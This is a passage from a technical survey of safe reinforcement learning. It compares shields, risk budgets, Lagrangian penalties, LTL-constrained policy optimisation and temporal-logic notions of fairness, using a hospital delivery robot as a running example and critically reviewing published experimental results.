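The shield allows an action if all its outcomes lie in the winning region. Of the four actions in the hall and the passage, this rules out one, going on from the passage to the landing. The stairs are still three moves away, so a cautious agent that looks one step ahead would miss them, but the game has no limit on the number of moves it considers. The allowed actions depend only on the current state of the game, provided that the agent observes it without delay, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes.

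Formulas with memory lead to larger games. In the main example of Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller fills a 100-litre tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. While it is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second. If the controller opened the valve at 94 litres, the tank could be full before the controller was allowed to close it, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and an ordinary computer built the shield in under a second.

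Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation would then be possible whatever the agent did afterwards. This guarantee depends on the abstraction. If the designer doesn't know whether the landing is wet, the abstraction has to include the slide, and the shield will unnecessarily keep a robot in a dry building off the landing.

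The method also works only for safety formulas. The algorithm starts deleting from lost states, and a liveness property such as G F B has none. A designer can still require visits to ward B by adding a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety formula.

### A list of safe actions or a replacement

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterward. A list hardly changes learning. The robot in the passage has only one action to choose from, and Q-learning runs on a smaller MDP without the blocked actions. If the learner can also observe the shield's state, Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee still applies, but it converges to the best policy that the shield allows.

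When the shield replaces an action, it is less obvious what the agent should learn from the reward. Suppose the robot chooses "go on" in the passage and the shield sends it back to the hall. The learner updates "go back", the action the robot carried out, as usual. It can also give "go on" a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid that action without ever trying it. Or it can give "go on" the same reward that "go back" earned. With the second option, both actions tend towards the same Q-value, and the robot might well pick the unsafe one if someone removed the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training with either option, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

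A shield that replaces unsafe actions works even with a policy that has already finished training. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. This lets the agent update several Q-values in one step. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

In another test, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine must surface, and the score stayed about the same. The shield's model of the grid worlds was exact, so those tests don't show how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

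Blocking actions can prevent the learner from finding the best policy, even when the rule has little to do with danger. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, compares two rules on a 4 × 4 grid. Under "never go right twice in a row", the agent can still try every action in every cell, because the rule blocks "right" only on some visits. Under "go right only after two moves up", the agent can never go right in the lower two rows, so it never learns the values of those actions. Chen gives an exact condition for when the agent can still learn the original optimal policy under a rule, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment.

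### When no action is perfectly safe

The game doesn't use the probabilities of outcomes, so it would block the short way to ward B whether one trip in ten ended in the corridor or one in a million. On the cautious agent's slippery grid, any action can end in any neighbouring cell, so the algorithm would delete the cells beside a hazard, then their neighbours, and eventually the whole grid, leaving no allowed actions.

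Probabilistic shields accept some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give each action a value v, the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. If v* is the value of the safest action in the same state, the shield allows an action when

δ × v ≤ v*

With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. The limit is relative to the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice that risk, which is 4% if the safest action has a 2% risk and 80% if it has a 40% risk. In the hall, where the long way carries no risk, the shield would block the short way for every δ above 0. Jansen and colleagues considered an absolute limit, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action.

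Each value is calculated as if the agent will act safely afterwards, so the shield doesn't bound the risk of a whole run. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability.

In tests on Pac-Man, the shield looked ten steps ahead, using a known maze and a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned by observing ghosts in small mazes. The table shows the percentage of 300 training episodes that ended in a loss, calculated from the win rates.

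| Maze | Ghosts | Lost without shield | Lost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 96% | 16% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 96% | 60% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 99% | 93% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, but computing the shield took almost six hours on a single processor core. In a second test, with forklifts sharing a warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

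*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits the total risk instead. The method adds a budget to the agent's state. This budget is the highest probability of an accident still allowed. When the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget. An unsafe state always counts as 1 in this average.

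Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 0.15 and takes the short way. The one-in-ten chance of ending in the corridor uses up 0.1. The remaining 0.05 covers the nine in ten cases where it arrives, so its new budget is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. This is too little for another trip by the short way. The robot could still take the short way with probability 0.56, but after that it would have to take the long way forever.

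Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy on this enlarged state space, including the half-trained policies the agent follows during learning, keeps the accident probability within the starting budget. They also prove that the best policy under the exact version of the shield is optimal among all policies that respect the limit. The rewards may be unknown, but the designer must know the probabilities of everything that affects safety. An algorithm uses these probabilities to compute an upper bound on the lowest accident probability achievable from each state. Ordinary value iteration would approach this lowest probability from below, so it could underestimate the risk.

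In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set limits from 0.1% for a video-streaming task, where the agent must not use the fast download rate too often, to 5% for grids with bombs. The limit was 1% for a Pac-Man game with one ghost and more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. They report that the shielded agent kept to the limit in every task, during and after training.

One task was the slippery bridge on which Mitta and colleagues had tested their agent. With the correct starting belief and a 1% limit on the risk of each action, that agent had accidents in 2.9% of its episodes. The budget instead limits the risk over a whole episode to 1%. The 200,000 training steps amount to at least 333 episodes, so this limit would still allow more than three accidents on average. The shielded agent also learned much more slowly on the bridge than an unshielded one, which immediately settled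 on the dangerous direct route.

Two other methods try to work without the known probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) also gives the agent a risk budget, but estimates the risk with a critic, a function that the agent learns from experience. The guarantee therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. The paper leaves ensuring safety early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, to future work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to options, which are multi-step actions such as "drive to ward B". Its critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete a whole option safely. The paper reports that, in LogiCity navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a step-by-step shield and task performance was equal.

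### Five steps ahead in Atari games

The rules of an Atari game are hidden inside an emulator, which makes it hard to write an abstraction, but a program can run the emulator forward and then return to an earlier state. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) first used this ability to check trained agents. It defined 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as "don't lose a life" and, for the shooting game *Assault*, "don't let the gun overheat". It then tested each of seven agents from 30 different starting points and counted a property as satisfied only if all 30 runs were safe.

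The agents passed 72 of these 301 checks, or 24%. All seven agents violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties held for all seven. Every agent let the gun overheat, although briefly pausing fire would have prevented it. Agents with higher scores tended to have more safe runs (correlation 0.69), but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time".

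One shield for emulated games simulates the next H steps before each action. It allows an action if at least one continuation stays safe for all H steps. One is enough because the game is deterministic once it has started, so the shield can later steer the agent onto that continuation. To save time, the shield tries the agent's own choices first and searches for alternatives only if those are unsafe. If no safe continuation exists, it lets the agent take its original action.

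With the shield looking five steps ahead (H = 5), two of the agents satisfied all the "shallow" properties, whose violations always result from actions in the last ten frames. But with or without the shield, one of these agents had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, and the other had none on 21. In *Bowling*, for instance, a throw that misses every pin goes wrong hundreds of frames before the miss. Looking that far ahead isn't feasible because, with 18 possible actions, there are up to 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 34 million of six.

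Giacobbe and colleagues added the shield after training, so their results don't show how safe the agents would have been while learning. Their method also needs an emulator that can return to an earlier state, which a physical robot can't do. Brorholt and colleagues assume only black-box access for their learned filter, so the agent can act and observe but can't return to an earlier state.

### Several agents with a shield each

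A shield for one robot has to treat a second robot as part of the environment. When two robots meet at a narrow hallway, shields designed for the worst case may keep both robots from entering. The robots may collide if each shield is designed on the assumption that the other robot will wait.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a shield that changes the probabilities of its actions instead of blocking some of them outright:

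new probability of a = old probability of a × P(safe | a) / P(safe)

Suppose a robot enters the hallway with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. Entering is safe half the time, and waiting is always safe, so the probability of a safe action, P(safe), is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The shield lowers the probability of entering to (0.6 × 0.5)/0.7 ≈ 0.43, which raises P(safe) from 0.7 to about 0.79.

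The designer of this kind of shield needs only a short logic program that estimates how safe each action is, not a full model of the environment, but the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Chatterji and Acar prove that shielded agents are at least as safe in expectation as the same agents without shields, but not that every step is safe. They contrast this with earlier "factored" shields for several agents, which guarantee safety at each step.

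Chatterji and Acar tested shields in small games where "safe" mostly means following a norm. In the stag hunt, for example, two players gain the most if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone loses. Chatterji and Acar report fewer violations and more cooperation with shields. Shielding only some of the players also helped, because it influenced how the others learned to play. These results concern cooperation more than physical safety, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would prevent robot collisions.

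### Deadlines during training

A robot in training must visit some places, such as a charging station, as well as avoid others. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces such requirements throughout training. It expresses them in signal temporal logic with a deadline for each visit, so a controller can work backwards from the deadline.

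They assume that the robot can move in any direction up to a known speed, and that the designer knows upper limits for outside disturbances and for the speed of moving targets. Nobody has to know where the targets will go. For a single target, the controller computes how much time the robot can spare:

spare time = time left − worst-case distance / (top speed − largest disturbance)

Suppose a moving charger is 10 metres away, its top speed is 0.2 metres per second, and the robot has 40 seconds to reach it. In the worst case, the charger moves 8 metres further away, so the robot has to cover 18 metres. With a top speed of 1.25 metres per second and disturbances of up to 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs 18 seconds, which leaves 22 to spare. The learner can explore freely while there is plenty of spare time. As the spare time runs out, the controller makes the smallest correction to the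 learner's action that keeps the robot on schedule. If there are several targets, the controller first finds a feasible order and then follows the tightest deadline.

Yüksel and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where the robot earned rewards for reaching a goal region and staying there. In the first task, it had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps:

G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger₁ ∨ charger₂)

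The violation rate during training was 0.44% in the first task. It was 4.8% in the second, where the robot also had to reach two randomly moving targets on time and stay with each for ten steps. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to the robot arriving slightly late. The detours reduced the rewards in both tasks, but more in the second.

The robot is provably at most ε/γ time steps late, where γ is a constant of the controller and ε measures how far the controller had to relax the schedule. But the controller chooses ε during the run, whenever the robot is too slow to meet the original condition, so the bound doesn't give a designer a maximum delay before training. The proof also depends on the simple motion model, and a robot that has to turn before it can drive would need a different calculation of travel time.

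### Shields and the cautious agent

The cautious agent needs much less information beforehand than most shields, but its promise is also weaker.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Promise during training | Cost in exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent (2020) | labels of nearby states and a belief about its own moves, which may be wrong | no proven limit on accidents | only the safest action at first, later all but those with a high worst-case risk |
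| Shield from a safety game | every outcome that each action may have | no violations | no action that could lead to an unavoidable danger, however unlikely |
| Shield with a risk budget | all probabilities that affect safety | a limit on the accident probability of each episode | risky actions only while the budget lasts, and a larger state space to learn |
| Signal temporal logic controller | a motion model and limits on speeds and disturbances | every visit on time or with bounded delay | time spent on detours |

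How much each method restricts exploration therefore depends on the environment. On the hospital's wet floor, the game-based shield lets the robot move freely between hall and passage from the first step, while the cautious agent initially takes only the action it considers safest. On the slippery grid, the game-based shield has no safe action to allow, but the cautious agent can still reach its target.

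The cautious agent and the shield also react differently to a mistake in the model. Suppose the abstraction left out the slide because nobody knew the landing was wet. Both robots might then go onto the landing and slide towards the stairs. If the cautious agent survived, it would revise its estimate for that move. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't learn. When the environment does something the abstraction rules out, their construction counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on.

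## What if violations are penalised instead of blocked?

A hospital wants quick deliveries as well as an undisturbed corridor. The robot then has an ordinary reward, paid for deliveries, and the formula G ¬unsafe is a side constraint on how it earns that reward. A constrained MDP expresses this by adding a cost for each step and a limit d. The agent has to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected total cost. If entering the corridor costs 1, J_C is the average number of entries per episode.

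### Learning the price of a violation

The usual way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which merges the two quantities into one objective, J_R − λ(J_C − d). As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, any standard algorithm can then train on the reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ is the weight of the penalty, and it changes during training:

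λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Here α is a step size. The penalty λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". The designer chooses how many violations are acceptable, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that the merchant's designers had to find by hand.

Each episode is a single trip to ward B. The short way has a return of 0.9 and an expected cost of 0.1, and the long way has a return of 0.8 and no cost. We set d to 0.04, α to 5 and the initial λ to 0.8, and we assume that the robot finds the best route for the current λ before each update.

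| Update | λ before | Short way, 0.9 − 0.1λ | Long way | Robot takes | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.80 | short way | 0.8 + 5 × 0.06 = 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | long way | 1.1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | short way | 0.9 + 5 × 0.06 = 1.2 |

The best policy within the limit takes the short route with probability 0.4, which gives a cost of exactly 0.04 and a return of 0.84. The robot never settles on this policy, because at λ = 1 every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Over many updates it takes the short route about 40% of the time, but its policy when training stops may be well over the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites a guarantee that the method converges to the optimal policy with infinite data, but in this example even the right λ would not determine which policy to choose.

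Training with neural networks oscillates as well. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess, so it responds late and then overshoots. They add terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing, and report better results on a standard set of safety tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after much tuning. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that learns a separate multiplier for every state makes the oscillation worse.

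### From a broken rule to a cost

As with rewards, the product with an automaton turns a condition on the whole run into a cost for each step. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPO-LTL, which builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method in which a neural network outputs action probabilities. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the average action in that state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and clips the change so that one batch of experience can't alter the policy too much.

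PPO-LTL runs one LDBA per rule alongside the agent. When a rule's automaton makes a transition that breaks the rule, it adds a cost, weighted by how serious the designer considers the breach. A rule that requires reaching a goal keeps adding costs until the agent gets there. PPO-LTL then estimates an advantage for the reward and one for each cost, and uses the combination

A_mix = A_r − (λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + …)

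in the PPO update. If an action has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4 for a rule with λ = 2, A_mix is −0.3, so the action becomes less likely even though it earned more than average. After each update, every rule's multiplier changes by the formula above. The monitoring is cheap: training for 200,000 steps took 235 seconds instead of 226.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Zones, where a robot moves among coloured areas under rules such as "avoid blue until green", and in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained two versions, one with a stricter cost limit than the other.

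| Method | Zones: reward | Zones: wall hits | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| PPO with rule-based overrides | 10.14 | 6.0% | 0.408 | 1.0% |
| PPO with a shield | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 7.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, looser | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 23.6% |

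Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO-LTL consistently reduces violations. But in Zones, plain PPO hit the wall least often, and wall hits don't measure whether the robot obeyed the temporal rules. The paper reports a cost for breaking those rules only for PPO-Lagrangian (56.98), so the methods can't be compared on it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that allows no violations if its model is correct, so the shielded agent's 12% violation rate can't come from a shield of that kind.

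The CARLA results look better, but each is an average over three training runs that varied widely. The strict version's collision rate is 0.143 ± 0.110 and plain PPO's is 0.262 ± 0.115. Another count in the same results gives the strict version 154 collisions and plain PPO 8. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of 164 as evidence that the shielded agent drives recklessly. A variant with a loose limit on collisions and no temporal rules completed 26.9% of the route, more than either version of PPO-LTL, but the spread was ±29.7 points.

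They also prove that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multipliers no longer help. But the error bound for the multipliers includes a term as large as the worst possible excess over the cost limit that doesn't shrink with more training. So the theorem doesn't show that the final policy stays within the limit.

### When the agent ignores the formula

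No single step violates G F B, so a penalty for violations can't make a robot patrol. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, reward satisfaction instead. Among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, they want the one with the highest ordinary return R. They maximise R + λV, where V is the return from visits to accepting states, discounted only at those visits. This λ stays fixed. If every policy outside the best group falls short of the highest V by more than ε, any λ above

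(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

is large enough, where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, λ has to be above 1,000. Since nobody normally knows ε, Shah and colleagues tune λ by trial.

A large λ does not help if the agent never reaches an accepting state by chance. In the FlatWorld test, the agent has to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one, and small purple regions give a bonus. If the agent finds the bonuses first, it learns to collect them instead of satisfying the formula.

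Cycle experience replay (CyclER) gives partial credit. Before training, it lists every path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next, leaving out detours. After a run, it checks how far the agent got along each path. Each new transition on a path with n transitions is worth 1/n, and the agent receives the rewards of the path with the highest total. Suppose a run visits red, then green, and ends. There are three paths:

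| Path | Credit for this run |
|---|---|
| all three regions at once | 0 |
| red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

CyclER selects the third, which is also the only one the agent can complete, because the regions don't overlap. Each transition earns a reward only once until the agent reaches the next accepting state, when the rewards reset. LCRL's frontier similarly rewards each accepting set once until a reset. In CyclER, the policy also observes which transitions it has already used, which avoids the frontier's ambiguity.

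Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER, a 2023 method by Voloshin and colleagues that rewards the agent only for reaching accepting states. In two harder environments, both simulated robot tasks, CyclER also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the next region or button.

| Method | FlatWorld: accepting visits, reward | Zones: accepting visits, reward | Buttons: accepting visits, reward |
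|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0, 45.3 | 1.8, −27.8 | 2.6, 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0, 103.4 | 0.0, −3.8 | 0.0, 118.8 |
| LCER without the ordinary reward | 0.8, 30.8 | 0.0, −2.7 | 0.6, 13.2 |

With the ordinary reward, LCER never satisfied the formula. Without that reward, it still rarely did, so the sparse reward is a problem by itself. In FlatWorld, results changed abruptly with λ. CyclER made no accepting visits at 200 and two per run at 300. The figures come from the best policies found during training. They don't show how often an agent entered the blue region after its last accepting visit, and two visits are only weak evidence that it would patrol forever.

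### Learning the worst moment instead of the total

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) addresses tasks whose safety rules change along the way, such as an obstacle the robot must avoid only until it reaches its first goal. Its method, ACQL, uses each automaton state to determine the condition that keeps the automaton out of a sink and the subgoals that move it forward.

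The agent observes the current subgoals, so it can learn from failures by hindsight experience replay. If the robot was heading for ward A but ended up in the lobby, the algorithm also stores the attempt as a successful trip to the lobby. The robot thus learns to reach places long before it first completes the task.

To handle safety, ACQL measures a margin at each step, positive if the agent is safe and negative if not. It learns to predict the smallest margin from that step on, rather than adding up costs. If the margins are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, the minimum is −0.1, and later safe steps can't raise it. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted minimum is above zero. ACQL therefore blocks actions too, but it judges them by a learned estimate and has no model to check them against.

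Manganaris and colleagues trained a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant" for 5 million steps on each task. For three of the five tasks, the table shows the share of successful test runs for the point mass, quadcopter and ant, in that order. The Logical Options Framework learns one policy per subgoal, and the other method uses reward machines with extra rewards for progress.

| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machines |
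|---|---|---|---|
| reach two goals in order | 84%, 100%, 99% | 99%, 99%, 91% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
| reach a goal, avoid an obstacle | 100%, 95%, 85% | 0%, 15%, 9% | 4%, 3%, 4% |
| patrol two goals, avoid an obstacle | 63%, 83%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

A patrol run counted as a success if the robot stayed safe for 1,000 steps and completed at least one round. The Logical Options Framework matches ACQL only on tasks without safety rules. In tests that removed one component at a time, success fell from 91.5% to 12.9% without hindsight replay. On tasks with safety rules, it fell from 75.4% to 4.6% when the agent predicted summed costs. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot arm in a cabinet, but they don't report the number of real runs.

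ACQL requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, which rules out F G docked. It also still constrains an average, the *expected* smallest margin. If a route's smallest margin is 0.2 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, the expected value is 0.13, and ACQL permits the route. It could permit the short way to ward B for the same reason.

### Training on recorded runs

An agent can also learn from recorded runs without acting at all. Sequence models do this in the way language models learn text, by predicting the next element of a run from the earlier ones. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a finite-trace formula to this training. The model generates sample runs, and a version of the formula's automaton that works with probabilities estimates the chance P that such a run satisfies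 the formula. The training loss is

α × (−log P) + (1 − α) × prediction error

Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the network directly to raise P. Raising P from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers −log P from 3.0 to 0.69.

On a small grid with bombs, a Decision Transformer, which generates actions to match a desired return, always hit a bomb when α was 0.4 or less. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it always reached one safely. A Trajectory Transformer, which also predicts the states that follow, improved much less. The share of its runs that avoided bombs rose from 35% to 50%, and the share that also reached a goal rose from 1.8% to 4.7%.

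Ansarifard and colleagues don't explain this difference. One possible reason is that P measures runs the model has predicted, so the model can raise P by predicting that bombs won't be in its way, without choosing safer actions.

### What a low average permits

With d = 0.04, the hospital allows one trip in 25 to end in the corridor, but a robot that uses this full allowance satisfies G ¬unsafe with probability 0. Setting d to 0 would fix this in principle, but λ could then never fall, so a single accident early in training would raise it permanently.

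An average also hides how violations are distributed. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of ten others. Its average cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with that limit, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

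In eight of their nine results, though, the ordinary average was over the limit too, so these algorithms often fail to meet even the constraint they train on. In the ninth, the average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and the algorithm hardly performed the task. On one of the navigation tasks, stricter constraints and constraints aimed at the worst episodes reduced the return to almost nothing and still left the worst tenth far above the limit. On two running tasks, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian one trained with a lower limit, brought the worst tenth within the limit while keeping a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works where safe episodes with a high return are common.

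Penalties give even less protection during training, because λ rises only after the agent has incurred costs. *Saute RL* recorded training costs on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals. The average cost per episode was 19.9 without a constraint, 16.7 with a Lagrangian method and 13.7 with the version by Stooke and colleagues. The 1% of episodes with the highest costs reached at least 68 without a constraint, 64 with the first Lagrangian method and 83 with the Stooke version.

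The main argument for penalties is that they work where nobody can compute a shield. They need labels and a cost signal but, as Manganaris and colleagues and Ansarifard and colleagues both point out, no model of the environment. Listing every possible outcome of every action is hardly feasible for an ant with eight joints or a car that steers by images, but ACQL and PPO-LTL could be trained on these tasks. The argument is strongest when the policy is trained in a simulator, where accidents harm no one. The finished policy still has to be good enough, and the ant failed more than a fifth of its patrol runs. A designer can compute the shield by hand for the delivery robot, whose hospital has five places.

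## Which kinds of fairness can a formula state?

The penalties and cost limits described so far apply to the robot's behaviour as a whole, so they don't distinguish a robot that neglects both wards a little from one that neglects only ward A. LTL can rule out permanent neglect with short formulas. Social fairness is harder to express in LTL because it usually depends on counts or on comparisons between runs.

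### Calls that nobody answers

Recurrence fairness comes from the study of programs that share a processor, where the scheduler must not leave any program waiting forever. Suppose ward A has a call light, and the label contains "waiting" while the light is on and "served" when the robot delivers something to the ward. Logicians distinguish three versions. Unconditional fairness is G F served, strong fairness is G F waiting → G F served, and weak fairness is F G waiting → G F served. The table also includes the response formula, G(waiting → F served). In all four runs, the robot never comes to the ward.

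| Call light in ward A | Unconditional | Response | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never on | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| on once, then off forever | violated | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| on and off in turn, forever | violated | violated | violated | satisfied |
| on forever | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Each formula implies the ones to its right. Weak fairness applies only if the light eventually stays on forever. If the light switches off after a minute and the patient has to press the button again, the robot can satisfy weak fairness without ever visiting. Strong fairness rules this out, but still lets the robot ignore a patient who calls once and gives up.

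Weak and strong fairness also give the learner different automata. Weak fairness is equivalent to G F(¬waiting ∨ served), a recurrence formula, so it has a deterministic Büchi automaton. Strong fairness is equivalent to F G ¬waiting ∨ G F served, which belongs to the reactivity class. Its LDBA needs an ε-move, which the agent takes when it guesses that the calls have stopped for good.

The robot can also satisfy strong fairness without delivering anything if it can stop the calls, for example by parking where it blocks the signal. Unconditional fairness prevents this, but it requires the robot to visit ward A even when the ward is empty.

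### The fairness that LCRL provides

LCRL's accepting frontier rewards the agent for repeatedly returning to every accepting set, which amounts to unconditional recurrence fairness. The patrol robot must therefore keep returning to both wards. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) list "safety, liveness and fairness guarantees" among the properties that LTL can express, using "fairness" in the logician's sense.

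Hasanbeig and colleagues specify an LTL task and safety during training for the cautious agent, but neither requirement concerns social fairness, meaning equitable treatment. Their experiments with LCRL and the cautious agent use grids, games and Mars rovers, where the agent has nothing to share out among people. Social fairness is also absent from the five directions for future work in Hasanbeig's thesis, which are abstraction for large MDPs, partial observability, multiple objectives, multiple agents and counterexample-guided program synthesis.

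### Eleven visits out of 1,024

Recurrence fairness allows very unequal shares of visits. Suppose that every step is a visit to one of the two wards. The robot visits ward A at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, and ward B at all other steps. This run satisfies G F A ∧ G F B because the robot always returns to both wards. But ward A gets only 11 of the first 1,024 visits. After about a million visits, it has had 21, and its share keeps falling towards zero.

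A robot with finite memory can't follow this schedule forever, because it would have to count longer and longer gaps. But it can visit ward A only once in every thousand visits. Whether LCRL's rewards discourage this depends on the discounting. If the discount applies at every step, each repeat visit to ward B delays the next reward, so the robot does best by alternating. If the discount applies only when a reward arrives, the 998 extra visits to ward B don't reduce the robot's return, so it has no incentive to treat the wards evenly. This second kind of discounting is the one that ranks policies correctly by satisfaction probability.

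A formula with a bounded wait excludes the doubling schedule:

G(A ∨ X(A ∨ X(A ∨ X A)))

The formula requires at least one visit to ward A in any four consecutive visits. The doubling schedule violates it at step 12, when the robot visits ward B for the fourth time in a row. On its own, the formula would allow the robot to stay in ward A forever, so the designer has to add the same requirement for ward B.

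Even then, the robot may repeat the pattern A, B, B, B forever. Ward A would get 256 of the first 1,024 visits and ward B 768, and the gap would keep growing. With a window of two visits instead of four, the robot has to alternate strictly. The two counts then never differ by more than one, but the robot can't visit a ward more often when that ward has more patients.

### Scoring the whole history

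Social fairness is often a matter of degree, and it can depend on when someone checks. In an example from *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a planner distributes 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. An "A-first" plan sends country A 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B the same amount in each of the last two. An "even" plan sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but under the A-first plan country B has none for the first two months.

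To express such differences, Alamdari and colleagues define a fairness scheme with three parts:

- The status function U maps the history so far to one number for each stakeholder, such as the doses a country has received.
- The filter B selects the moments at which to assess the status.
- The extended aggregation function turns the list of selected statuses into a single score.

Their four notions of fairness differ in the moments they select. Long-term fairness considers only the end. Periodic fairness checks after every p steps, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness checks when some condition on the process holds, such as the delivery of a certain number of doses. (It has nothing to do with a bounded wait.)

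In the vaccine example, we can score each moment as the negative of the gap between the two totals, in thousands of doses, and add up the scores.

| Notion | Moments | A-first plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | month 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic, every two months | months 2 and 4 | −40 | 0 |
| Anytime | every month | −80 | 0 |
| Bounded, from 60,000 doses on | months 3 and 4 | −20 | 0 |

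Instead of the gap, a designer could use the status of the worst-off stakeholder or the product of all statuses. The sum of statuses measures total benefit, but it is the same whether one country gets 80,000 doses or the doses are split evenly. The framework leaves the designer to choose between these measures on ethical grounds.

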